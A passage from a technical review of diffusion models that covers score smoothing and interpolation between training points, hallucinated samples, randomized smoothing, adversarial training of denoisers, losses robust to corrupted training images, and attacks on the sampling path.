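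Finally, neural networks smooth the score even when no smoothing is deliberately added. At low noise, the function that minimises the training loss jumps wherever the nearest training point changes, but networks learn gradual variation before they learn jumps. *Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) gives this as its reason for smoothing a score deliberately.

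### Training points at −1 and +1

Take the earlier example of two data points at $-1$ and $+1$, now with $\sigma=0.1$. The empirical score, $(\tanh(100x)-x)/0.01$, is about 50 at $x=0.5$.

Now average it over a half-width of 0.8, from $-0.3$ to $1.3$. The nearest training point is $+1$ over a length of 1.3 and $-1$ over a length of 0.3, so its average position is $(1.3-0.3)/1.6=0.625$. The averaged score is $(0.625-0.5)/0.01=12.5$. With a half-width of 1, the average position is 0.5 and the score is 0. In general, for a half-width $w$ and any $x$ between $-w$ and $w$,

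$$\bar s(x)=\left(\frac1w-1\right)\frac{x}{\sigma^2},$$

while outside that range the score hardly changes. At $w=1$ the pull disappears everywhere between the two points. A wider window reverses it: with $w=1.25$ the score at 0.5 is $-10$, which pulls towards the midpoint, where there is no training point at all.

The next table compares this plain average with the density-weighted average over the same window. The density-weighted average is the score of the data distribution after adding uniform noise as wide as the window.

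| Position | Half-width | Empirical score | Plain average | Density-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05, beside a training point | 0.05 | $-5$ | $-5$ | $-4.6$ |
| 0.02, near the midpoint | 0.05 | 94 | 38 | 90 |
| 0.5, between the points | 0.8 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.04 |

Near a training point, the two averages are almost equal because the density varies little over the window. Near the midpoint, the density at the right end of the window is about 45 times that at the left end, so the weighted average gives little weight to the scores on the left, and the jump between the two points stays almost as sharp as before. At 0.5, nearly all the probability in the wide window lies within 0.3 of the training point at $+1$, where the scores on either side cancel.

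The operations also differ away from the data. If the two points lie on a horizontal line in the plane, the vertical score is $-x_2/\sigma^2$, which is linear, so averaging it over a symmetric window leaves it unchanged. Averaging can thus remove the pull between the training points while leaving the off-manifold slope at $-100$. Uniform noise with a half-width of 0.8 in each coordinate would instead raise the vertical variance from 0.01 to 0.22. The spectral penalty also widens the data in this direction.

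Softening the weights also preserves the off-manifold slope, but it does not flatten the score between the points. The horizontal score becomes $(\tanh(100x/T)-x)/0.01$, which at $x=0.5$ is 26 for $T=50$ and $-4$ for $T=100$. With $T=50$, the places where the score vanishes and points come to rest move slightly inwards, from $\pm1$ to $\pm0.96$. At $T=100$ and above, they merge at the midpoint.

### How samples come to rest between training points

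A sampler can still reach the training points when the pull towards them is weaker. Suppose the half-width stays at 0.8 while the noise falls to zero. Under the probability flow ODE, a point at 0.5 when $\sigma=0.1$ drifts to 0.8 by $\sigma=0.015$. It then continues to 1, so the model still reproduces a training point, but later in sampling.

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) studies a window with half-width $1-\kappa\sigma$, for a constant $\kappa$, which widens as the noise falls. With $\kappa=2$, the half-width is 0.8 at $\sigma=0.1$ and approaches 1 as the noise approaches zero. The ODE then has an exact solution. Starting from $\sigma=0.1$, a point $x$ between $-0.8$ and $0.8$ ends at $x/0.8$, so 0.5 moves only to 0.625. A point outside that range still ends at the nearest training point.

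Chen also argues that networks learn approximately this function. For a network with one hidden layer and one input, a penalty on the size of the weights is essentially a penalty on

$$R[f]=\int |f''(x)|\,dx ,$$

the total bending of the function $f$ that the network computes. Chen's theorem considers all functions whose mean squared error, measured as predicted noise, is below a limit $\varepsilon<0.015$. At low enough noise, the averaged score with a suitable $\kappa$ satisfies the limit, and its bending is at most $1+8\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the smallest possible. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that factor is 1.8, so other functions could bend noticeably less, and the theorem does not prove that training finds the averaged score.

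The theorem also covers little interpolation between two training points, because it requires $\kappa$ to be at least about 1.9 in that case. When noise is added to the training points and the ODE is then run, the share of points that end strictly between them is at most the probability that a Gaussian variable falls more than $\kappa$ standard deviations below its mean. For $\kappa=1.9$ that is under 3%, and all the others return exactly to a training point. One of Chen's experiments used $\kappa=1.2$, which would allow up to 11.5% for two points but violates the limit on the error.

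In that experiment, four training points lay on a line in the plane. The exact empirical score carried noisy points back to those four points. The averaged score and a trained network both left samples spread along the line. In all three cases, the spread perpendicular to the line shrank to zero. Stopping the exact sampler early cannot produce samples spread only along the line, because it leaves some noise in every direction.

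Chen also trained networks, without any weight penalty, on 4, 8 or 16 points spaced evenly around a circle. The samples fell near the straight lines between neighbouring points and formed a polygon. The middle of each side lies inside the circle, by 29% of the radius for four points, 8% for eight and 2% for sixteen. Interpolation therefore recovers a curved set only if the training points are close together relative to its radius of curvature. Similar interpolation appeared on pieces of a sphere placed in 20 dimensions. All these networks were small, with two or three layers.

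### Smoothed scores without a network, and softened weights

Scarvelis and colleagues generated images from an averaged empirical score, without a score network. Their sampler computes the nearest-point average $c$ at $M$ randomly shifted copies of the input and takes the mean. They prove that, with small enough steps, every sample converges to the plain average of $M$ training points, with repeats allowed. For training points at $-1$ and $+1$ and $M=2$, the only possible samples are $-1$, 0 and 1.

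Scarvelis and colleagues tested smoothing on 500 training points from a two-dimensional checkerboard. A little smoothing brought the samples closer to the true distribution, but more smoothing spread them over the whole region spanned by the training points, including the empty squares. On photographs of butterflies at 128 by 128 pixels, the method had a Kernel Inception Distance (a measure similar to the FID, where lower is better) of 0.0114, against 0.0220 for a diffusion model trained for about five hours. The butterflies line up well from one photograph to the next, so their averages still look like butterflies, though with softer detail. Scarvelis and colleagues do not expect the method to work in pixel space for most images, so for faces they averaged the codes of an autoencoder instead.

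Yao and Paulin found the same sensitivity to smoothing for data on a circle. Too little smoothing reproduced the training points, and too much collapsed the samples towards averages. To address this, they keep the mean and covariance of the samples equal to those of the training data at every step.

In *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wright (2026) trained networks on softened weights. They first removed the noise level from the network's input, which already spreads the weight over more training images. At low noise, they then used a temperature of $1/\sigma$ or higher and shared the weight among the $K$ nearest training images.

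Their small test set had 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, which are wild cats. They counted a generated picture as memorised if its nearest training picture was less than two thirds as far away as the second nearest. On CIFAR-10 this measure did not distinguish the models, so they searched 100,000 generated images for close matches and checked the candidates by eye. Many of the matches were to three pictures of cars that occur repeatedly in the training data.

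| Training | Memorised cats, per 1,000 | CIFAR-10 matches, per 100,000 | Matches without the three cars | CIFAR-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 128 | 514 | 324 | 6.5 |
| Without the noise level as input | 92 | 447 | 264 | 7.3 |
| Also with softened weights, $T=1/\sigma$, $K=30$ | 11 | 426 | 172 | 8.1–8.3 |

Softening nearly eliminated copying on the small dataset but only halved it on CIFAR-10, even with the cars excluded. When the cars were included, a softened model that used ten neighbours produced 530 matches, more than the standard model. Sharing weight among neighbours cannot reduce copying if the nearest neighbours are copies of the same picture.

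The test for memorised cats also favours blends, because a picture halfway between two training pictures is equally far from both and passes whether or not it looks like a real animal. The FID gives some idea of the loss in quality. At the stronger setting of $T=7/\sigma$ and $K=100$, it rose to 50.8 when Zhou and colleagues chose neighbours by pixel distance, but stayed at 8.0 when they used the features of an image-recognition network. This suggests that the damage came from mixing unrelated images.

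Zhou and colleagues also compared trained networks with the empirical score at $\sigma=0.01$. The two directions differed by about 6 degrees on the cats and about 43 degrees on CIFAR-10. The researchers take the larger angle as evidence that the network smooths the score. But the score of the real distribution would also differ from the empirical score, because it contains no information about which training image lies behind a noisy input. The angle shows that the network did not learn the empirical score on CIFAR-10, but not what it learned instead.

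### Samples that match no real data

Interpolation is useful if real data exist between the training points and harmful otherwise. In the two-point example, the empirical log-density at the midpoint is 49 nats below its value at a training point. Averaging over a half-width of 0.8 reduces the drop to 10 nats, and a half-width of 1 removes it. If $-1$ and $+1$ are samples from a uniform distribution on that interval, the flat density is correct. If they represent two separate kinds of object, it makes an impossible object as probable as a real one. The training set is the same in both cases, so it cannot determine how much smoothing is right.

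*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) tests a case where smoothing the score does harm. The paper's diffusion model was trained on 50,000 points from three narrow Gaussians centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Halfway between neighbouring centres, the true density is about $10^{-22}$ of its peak value, but some of the 100 million points the model generated still fell in these gaps. Training on more data made such points rarer, and moving the third centre from 3 to 4 made them rarer in the widened gap. On a grid of 25 Gaussians, the stray points appeared only between nearest neighbours.

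At low noise, the learned score was visibly smoother than the true score in the gaps between clusters. When Aithal and colleagues used the true score in the same sampler, no samples fell in those gaps. This is good evidence that the error came from the learned score, not the sampling method.

The evidence is less direct for images. In one dataset, each picture had separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape was present half the time. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. Aithal and colleagues found that pictures with two squares lay between two groups of ordinary pictures in a two-dimensional map of the network's internal features, although such pictures are not pixel averages of two training pictures. They offer the same explanation for extra and missing fingers in the output of a model they trained on 5,000 photographs of hands.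 A map of features is much weaker evidence than the test with the true score, which nobody can repeat for hands.

Many of these failures were detectable during sampling because the predicted clean image kept changing in the late denoising steps. For the shapes, a threshold on this variation removed 95% of the faulty pictures and kept 95% of the good ones. For a manually labelled set of generated hands, it removed 80% of the faulty pictures and kept 81% of the good ones.

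Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, varied the smoothness deliberately. In a one-dimensional mixture, a stronger penalty on the network's weights made the learned score smoother and put more samples between the peaks. So did a smaller training set. They also prove a lower bound on the model's density at a distance $r$ from a dense region,

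$$p_\theta(x)\ge C\exp\!\left(-Sr-\tfrac{L}{2}r^2\right),$$

where $C$ is the lowest density on the region's edge, $S$ is the greatest length of the score and $L$ is its greatest steepness. A flat score therefore guarantees some probability outside the data. The reverse does not follow, since a larger $L$ only lowers the minimum and the actual density could stay where it was.

A training term meant to make the score steeper reduced faulty samples by up to about 25%. Measuring the steepness directly would take too much computation, so the term estimates it from the variance that the network predicts for each denoising step. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also sharpens the score between modes, using the score's second derivatives.

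These methods do the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues recommend. The two goals conflict only where no real images lie between the training images. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that some interpolations are desirable, such as new combinations of attributes.

### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing has a more established role in defending classifiers. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The method comes with a guarantee, called a certificate. If the noise has standard deviation $\tau$ and the winning label has probability $q>\tfrac12$, no perturbation with an L2 length below

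$$\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function. For $\tau=0.5$ and $q=0.99$, this length is 1.16. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. In practice one estimates $q$ from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty.

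Some defences, including one that Hedayatnia and colleagues worked on, denoise each noisy copy with a diffusion model before classifying it. The certificate covers the final label, but it does not show that the denoised images or the scores used to produce them are stable or correct.

Averaging over Gaussian noise gives a similar guarantee for part of the score. If a function's output has length at most $B$, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$ limits its steepness to $B\sqrt{2/\pi}/\tau$. The score itself has no such bound $B$, because $-x/\sigma^2$ grows without limit, but the nearest-point average $c$ stays within the range of the training data. In the two-point example, $B=1$. Moving the input from $-0.05$ to $0.05$ changes the original $c$ from nearly $-1$ to nearly $1$. With $\tau=0.46$, which has the same spread as the window of half-width 0.8, the averaged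 $c$ changes by at most 0.17.

This bound is too weak to help for images. If pixel values run from $-1$ to 1, a CIFAR-10 image can have a length of up to 55, and no two images are more than 111 apart. For $\tau=0.5$ and a perturbation of length 3.3, the bound allows the output to move by 292. Averaging a trained network over 100 noisy inputs would also take 100 times the computation. A certificate of stability would not prove accuracy either. With a half-width of 1, the log-density between the two training points is perfectly stable, but if the data form two clusters, it is wrong by 49 nats at the midpoint.

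In their work on interpolation, Chen, Scarvelis and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues all measured what their models generate, but none of them attacked a smoothed score or certified one. The closest result is a calculation by Zhou and colleagues with 200 CIFAR-10 images. At 1,000 inputs near the midpoints between pairs of images, they computed how much one small sampling step can stretch a tiny difference between two inputs. The average factor was 27.8 for the ordinary empirical score, and for the softened score it was 1.8 at $T=100$ and just under 1 at $T=800$. Softening makes the score much less sensitive between training images. But they used the formula for the empirical score instead of a trained network, and random points near the midpoints instead of points chosen by an attack.

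Evidence that smoothing helps a model generalise therefore doesn't show that the model resists attacks. An attacker can move an input away from the data, where averaging leaves the slope of a linear score unchanged.

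## Training the denoiser on perturbed inputs

Adversarial training is more selective than averaging a score, which changes the score everywhere, including where it was already right. The method searches for perturbations that cause large errors and trains the network on them. For a classifier, each training step searches for the small change to a picture that most raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. The picture's correct label stays the same, but a denoiser's correct output changes with its input, so adversarial training for a denoiser needs a different target.

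### Why the target has to move

Take one pixel with a clean value of 1, a noise value of 0.2, and a noise level at which $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$. The noisy value is $\sqrt{0.5}\times 1+\sqrt{0.5}\times 0.2 = 0.849$, and a noise predictor should output 0.2. Now an attacker adds 0.1, so the network receives 0.949. If it still outputs 0.2, the clean value it implies is

$$\frac{0.949-\sqrt{0.5}\times 0.2}{\sqrt{0.5}} = 1.141 .$$

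To recover the clean pixel value of 1, the denoiser has to output $0.2+0.1/\sqrt{0.5}=0.341$. In general, perturbing the noisy input by $\delta$ requires the equivariant target $\epsilon+\delta/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which shifts with the input. If the target stays at $\epsilon$, the implied clean image moves by $\delta/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, which is largest at high noise. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, the same perturbation of 0.1 would move the pixel by 1, half of its range.

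A network that predicts the score needs a training target that changes with the perturbation, falling by $\delta/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, or 0.2 here. If the network predicted the clean image instead, its target would stay at 1, just as a classifier's label stays "cat" when its input is perturbed.

In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) applied the rule used for classifiers to a noise predictor, penalising any difference between its outputs for the original and perturbed inputs. On CIFAR-10, this gave an FID of 356.9, compared with 7.2 for ordinary training. On three-dimensional data lying near a plane, the generated points missed the plane altogether.

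### A denoiser that corrects too much

The equivariant target is also flawed, because perturbing the input should sometimes change even a perfect denoiser's estimate of the clean image. With data at $-1$ and $+1$, the estimate should switch from one to the other when the noisy input moves across the midpoint. The equivariant target instead assigns the original and perturbed inputs the same image, the one the training example started from.

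A Gaussian example gives the size of the effect. Let the clean data have variance $s^2$, let the noisy value be $\tilde x = x+\sigma\epsilon$, and let the network predict the noise as $a\tilde x$. Add a random $\delta$ to the noise, and penalise the squared gap between $\delta$ and the resulting change in the prediction, with weight $\lambda$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}(a\tilde x-\epsilon)^2+k\,(a\sigma-1)^2,\qquad k=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2],$$

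and its minimiser is

$$a=\frac{\sigma}{\dfrac{s^2}{1+k}+\sigma^2}.$$

This is the correct predictor for data with variance $s^2/(1+k)$, so the network learns a distribution that is too narrow. The spectral penalty of Yeats and colleagues made the learned distribution too wide.

If $s=\sigma=0.1$ and $k=1$, the share of a perturbation that remains after denoising falls from a half to a third, so the denoiser becomes more stable. But the steepness of the score rises from 50 to 67, which makes the log-likelihood more sensitive to the same perturbation. Protecting the denoiser this way could therefore make attacks on the likelihood easier.

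### Errors that the sampler makes for itself

A denoiser can encounter unfamiliar inputs even without an attacker. It is trained on real images plus Gaussian noise, but during sampling it receives its own previous output, which contains its earlier errors and the error from taking steps of finite size. These errors make the sampler drift onto inputs unlike those seen in training, where a low average training error gives little assurance of accuracy. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to counter this drift.

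They start from a bound on the divergence between the sampler's noisy images and real noisy images, which grows with every step. To stop the growth, they train on the worst distribution of inputs within a fixed divergence of the real one. If the loss stays small under that distribution at every step, the final error does not accumulate. They then prove that this problem is equivalent to ordinary noise prediction with some unknown shift $\delta_t$ in the input. Since nobody knows the shift, they guard against the worst one up to a length $\eta$:

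$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\eta}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\right\|^2 .$$

The step from distributions to small perturbations is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on a bound for the probability that the shift is small, and at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ that bound is vacuous unless the allowed change, summed over all pixels, is more than 1. Support for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

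Ordinary PGD would need several gradient computations before each update of the weights. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using every gradient twice:

1. Draw a clean image, a noise level and a noise vector, and set $\delta=0$.
2. Compute the loss and backpropagate once, which gives its gradient with respect to both $\delta$ and the weights.
3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance along its gradient to raise the loss, and update the weights to lower it.
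4. Repeat the last two steps on the same image, for three or five rounds in total.

For the same number of weight updates, this was 2.6 times as fast as PGD and gave similar or better images. The perturbations are small compared with the noise, which has a length of about 39 for a CIFAR-10 image at $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$. The first round uses no perturbation, and at the largest settings (five rounds and a distance of 0.5) the perturbation in the last round has a length of at most 2.

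Wang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. For comparison, they gave the same models the same amount of further ordinary training. They also tested ADM-IP, an earlier method that adds Gaussian noise to the input but leaves the target unchanged. The table gives the FID on ImageNet with DPM-Solver, a fast deterministic sampler.

| Sampling steps | Original model | Further ordinary training | ADM-IP | Adversarial training |
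|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.72 | 27.82 | 32.43 | 17.36 |
| 8 | 10.06 | 9.97 | 9.94 | 6.55 |
| 10 | 7.21 | 7.22 | 8.87 | 5.78 |
| 20 | 4.69 | 4.64 | 9.16 | 4.56 |
| 50 | 4.24 | 4.15 | 9.68 | 4.34 |

With 5 sampling steps, adversarial training lowered the FID from 27.72 to 17.36, while further ordinary training gave no such gain. The advantage disappeared with 50 steps. One would expect this pattern if the method corrects drift, because fewer, larger steps cause more drift. On CIFAR-10 with a sampler that adds fresh noise, however, adversarial training did slightly worse than further ordinary training at 5 steps, with an FID of 37.15 against 36.91.

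Leaving the target unchanged does not always give worse results. ADM-IP does this and did badly here, but on ImageNet, with the noisy sampler and 50 steps, it had the best FID of the four, 3.83 against 4.01 for adversarial training. Adding a small random perturbation without changing the target slightly reduces the predicted noise, which evidently helps with some samplers. The very poor FID of 356.9 came from a penalty on any difference between outputs.

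The results show faint signs of the predicted narrowing. On ImageNet with another deterministic sampler and 10 steps, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) rose from 0.58 to 0.62, while recall (the share of real images that the model covers) fell from 0.58 to 0.56. On CIFAR-10, both precision and recall rose.

The same idea also improved a latent consistency model, which maps a noisy latent code to a clean one in a few steps. Its FID fell from 25.43 to 23.34 with one sampling step and from 12.62 to 10.68 with eight. Because this network outputs the clean code, its training target stays the same when the input is perturbed.

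Despite the paper's title, these measurements all concern generation. They show that the network handles its own errors better, but those errors are not chosen adversarially. A network could handle them well and still fail on a perturbation that PGD would find.

### Perturbations nearly as large as the noise

Briglia and colleagues keep the ordinary denoising loss and add a second term:

$$\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\epsilon\right\|^2+\lambda_t\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^{\delta},t)-\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\delta\right]\right\|^2 ,$$

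where $x_t^\delta=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon+\delta)$. They add $\delta$ to the noise before scaling it, so the target shifts by exactly $\delta$. In other respects it is the same shift that Wang and colleagues use. The second term compares two outputs of the network with each other, which is meant to make the output vary smoothly around each noisy image.

The perturbation is either random or adversarial. The adversarial version starts from a random point and takes one step along the sign of the gradient to increase the change in the predicted noise. Its size grows with the noise level. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ it can change each coordinate by about 0.53, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. On a CIFAR-10 image, this gives an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 29, about fifteen times that of the largest perturbation in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. This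 difference in size may be the main reason the two methods affect clean data so differently, although one also fine-tunes a trained model while the other trains from scratch.

Briglia and colleagues ran tests with known answers on points near a plane, three Gaussian clusters, and artificial butterfly pictures. They made the butterfly pictures by fitting a 25-dimensional flat subspace to real photographs and drawing new pictures from it, so they could measure exactly how far a generated picture lay from the subspace. With clean training data, the ordinary and adversarially trained models did about equally well. When 90% of the training pictures contained Gaussian noise, the ordinary model's pictures lay much further from the subspace than the adversarially trained model's.

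Distance from the subspace measures only off-manifold error. A model that produced the same acceptable butterfly every time would score well, so this test can't detect a distribution that has become too narrow. The plots of the three-dimensional experiments show this narrowing. Briglia and colleagues report that the generated data vary less, though all the clusters remain, and that the score field becomes stronger. Both findings agree with the Gaussian calculation.

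### Learning from corrupted images

The most striking results come from Briglia and colleagues, who added Gaussian noise to 90% of the training images, without giving the model any information about which images were noisy or how much noise they contained, and computed the FID against clean images. LSUN Bedroom is a collection of bedroom photographs.

| Training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
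|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 7.2 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.1 | 58.1 | 24.7 |
| CIFAR-10, noise 0.2 | 102.7 | 24.8 |
| CelebA, clean | 3.5 | 19.8 |
| CelebA, noise 0.1 | 54.9 | 14.5 |
| CelebA, noise 0.2 | 96.0 | 16.5 |
| LSUN Bedroom, clean | 9.9 | 57.1 |
| LSUN Bedroom, noise 0.1 | 53.8 | 44.1 |
| LSUN Bedroom, noise 0.2 | 95.9 | 44.3 |

An ordinary model learns the noise as part of the data and reproduces it, while the adversarially trained model mostly leaves it out. On ImageNet, the improvement was larger at the higher noise level (from 129.4 to 80.3) than at the lower one (from 97.6 to 83.8).

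On clean data, adversarial training raised FID fourfold on CIFAR-10 and almost sixfold on the other two datasets, though Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight. The generated pictures lose background clutter and fine detail. Surprisingly, the adversarially trained models did better with noisy training images than with clean ones on all three datasets. This may be because the training removes a certain amount of variation whatever its source, so it removes less real detail when some of that variation is noise.

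The Gaussian formula explains only part of this. With the published settings, $k$ is about 0.2 at the noise level that matters most for corruption of size 0.1, and this would reduce the noise in the generated images only from 0.1 to about 0.09. A real network evidently removes much more of the noise than a linear one would.

Making the perturbations adversarial rather than random mattered a great deal. With random perturbations, the FID on corrupted CIFAR-10 was worse than with ordinary training at noise 0.1 (79.2) and better at noise 0.2 (68.0). Adversarial training takes 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. Using it only for the last 100 passes over CelebA took less time and gave an FID of 23.3 at noise 0.1, compared with 14.5 when it was used throughout.

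Other methods for noisy data require information about which images are noisy and how noisy they are. When Briglia and colleagues withheld or falsified this information for one such method, its FID on CIFAR-10 was between 94 and 110. In one version, the method was given the noise level, but only 10% of its labels for clean and noisy images were right, which is worse than guessing. The comparison shows that such methods depend on good information, but not how they compare when that information is available.

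In an earlier preprint of the work, *What is Adversarial Training for Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2025) described their method as making no assumptions about the noise. The final version drops that phrase from its abstract and adds the ImageNet results, the fine-tuning and the comparison with the noise-aware method. On photographs, both versions test only Gaussian corruption, the kind a denoiser is best suited to remove.

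### Less copying and fewer steps

Briglia and colleagues also claim that their models memorise less. They generated 50,000 images from an ordinary model and 50,000 from an adversarially trained one, both trained on clean CIFAR-10, and compared each image with the training set using the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. Fewer images from the adversarially trained model had a similarity above 0.9, which roughly means the same picture. But that model's images are also smoother and further from real photographs, so they would resemble any photograph less. Comparing both sets with test images as well would distinguish reduced memorisation from this general drop in similarity.

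Their evidence on faster sampling is weaker. With 300 steps, the ordinary model had an FID of 224 and the adversarially trained one had 38. But Wang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 model reached an FID of 4.55 in 50 steps, so the 224 is probably due more to the sampler's settings than to ordinary training.

### A loss that gives outliers less weight

Corruption can also mean that some training images don't belong in the dataset at all. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, leave the inputs alone and change the loss. For an error $e$ they use

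$$H_c(e)=c^2\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{e^2}{c^2}}-1\right),$$

which is close to $e^2/2$ for small errors and grows only in proportion to $|e|$ for large ones. With $c=0.1$, an error of 1 pulls on the weights ten times as hard as an error of 0.01. Under squared error it would pull a hundred times as hard.

The drawback is that the network no longer learns the exact score, because that depends on training with squared error. If a noisy input came from $+1$ with probability 0.7 and from $-1$ with probability 0.3, the correct denoiser output is the mean, 0.4, but a loss close to absolute error favours an output near $+1$. Such ambiguity is greatest at high noise. Khrapov and colleagues make $c$ smallest there because they consider the early sampling steps most vulnerable to outliers, and they use a larger $c$ at low noise to preserve detail.

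They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on seven subjects and styles after replacing up to 45% of the training pictures with unrelated ones. At 45%, similarity to the intended pictures fell by an average of 0.20 with squared error and 0.10 with the new loss. The new loss did better on five of the seven and clearly worse on the other two, where similarity had barely fallen with squared error. In a speech model that learned a new voice from 16 recordings mixed with 4 of another speaker, the new loss improved the worst outputs more than the average ones.

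Khrapov and colleagues did not test their method on deliberately poisoned training images, and they expect it to fail if an attacker has altered the entire dataset. Briglia and colleagues later corrupted nearly the whole dataset, but with random noise, so they did not test deliberate poisoning either.

### Attacks on the sampling path

Only Briglia and colleagues attacked their models. At some of the 1,000 generation steps, their attacker looks for the change to the current noisy image that most alters the next one. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to one standard deviation of the noise that the sampler adds at that step. The table gives the resulting FID. The stronger attack uses PGD and averages each gradient over five random draws.

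| Steps attacked | Ordinary, one gradient step | Adversarial training, one gradient step | Ordinary, averaged PGD | Adversarial training, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 49.8 | 19.3 | 57.6 | 25.9 |
| 500 | 131.7 | 52.0 | 132.7 | 61.2 |
| 750 | 190.4 | 90.7 | 196.0 | 100.2 |
| 1,000 | 243.4 | 127.7 | 248.6 | 132.6 |

Adversarial training roughly halved the FID under every attack. The smallest figure, 19.3, is hard to interpret because Briglia and colleagues don't name the dataset. It is lower than the FID of any of their models trained on clean data in the earlier table, which were measured without an attack. If the model was one of those, a mild attack did no measurable harm, perhaps because it restored some of the texture that training had removed.

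This attack requires access to the sampler at every step, so someone outside the system could not normally carry it out. Briglia and colleagues present it as a tool for analysing sensitivity, and it is still a fair test of sensitivity if the attack is effective.

These attacks were hardly adapted to the defence, meaning that their design took little account of it. The appendix reduces the attacker's objective to the change in the predicted noise, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t+\delta)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\|^2$. The training perturbations had already maximised this quantity, so the test repeats the training in a slightly stronger form. The PGD version did little more damage than a single step. It takes 20 steps, each a twentieth of the limit, so a coordinate that starts near zero can reach the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout.

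The objective can also rise when the denoiser removes the perturbation, the same flaw that weakened the noise-prediction attack on pixel-space models. If the network were perfectly equivariant, the change in its output would equal $\delta$ whatever the direction of $\delta$, and the gradient would point along the attacker's random starting perturbation. An adapted attacker would maximise $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^\delta,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\delta\|$, the part of the perturbation that the denoiser fails to remove. A better attack would differentiate through the remaining steps to maximise the damage to the finished image. Wang and colleagues use nearly the first of these objectives to search for perturbations during training, but they tested no attacks.

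Stronger attacks might matter as much here as they did for purifiers. An adversarially trained denoiser should remove more of an off-manifold perturbation than an ordinary one, which might make it a better purifier, but it should also erase more of the detail that a classifier needs. Hedayatnia and colleagues retrained only the classifier, so their results do not show which effect is larger. A direct comparison would pair each denoiser with the same classifier and attack both combinations with exact gradients.
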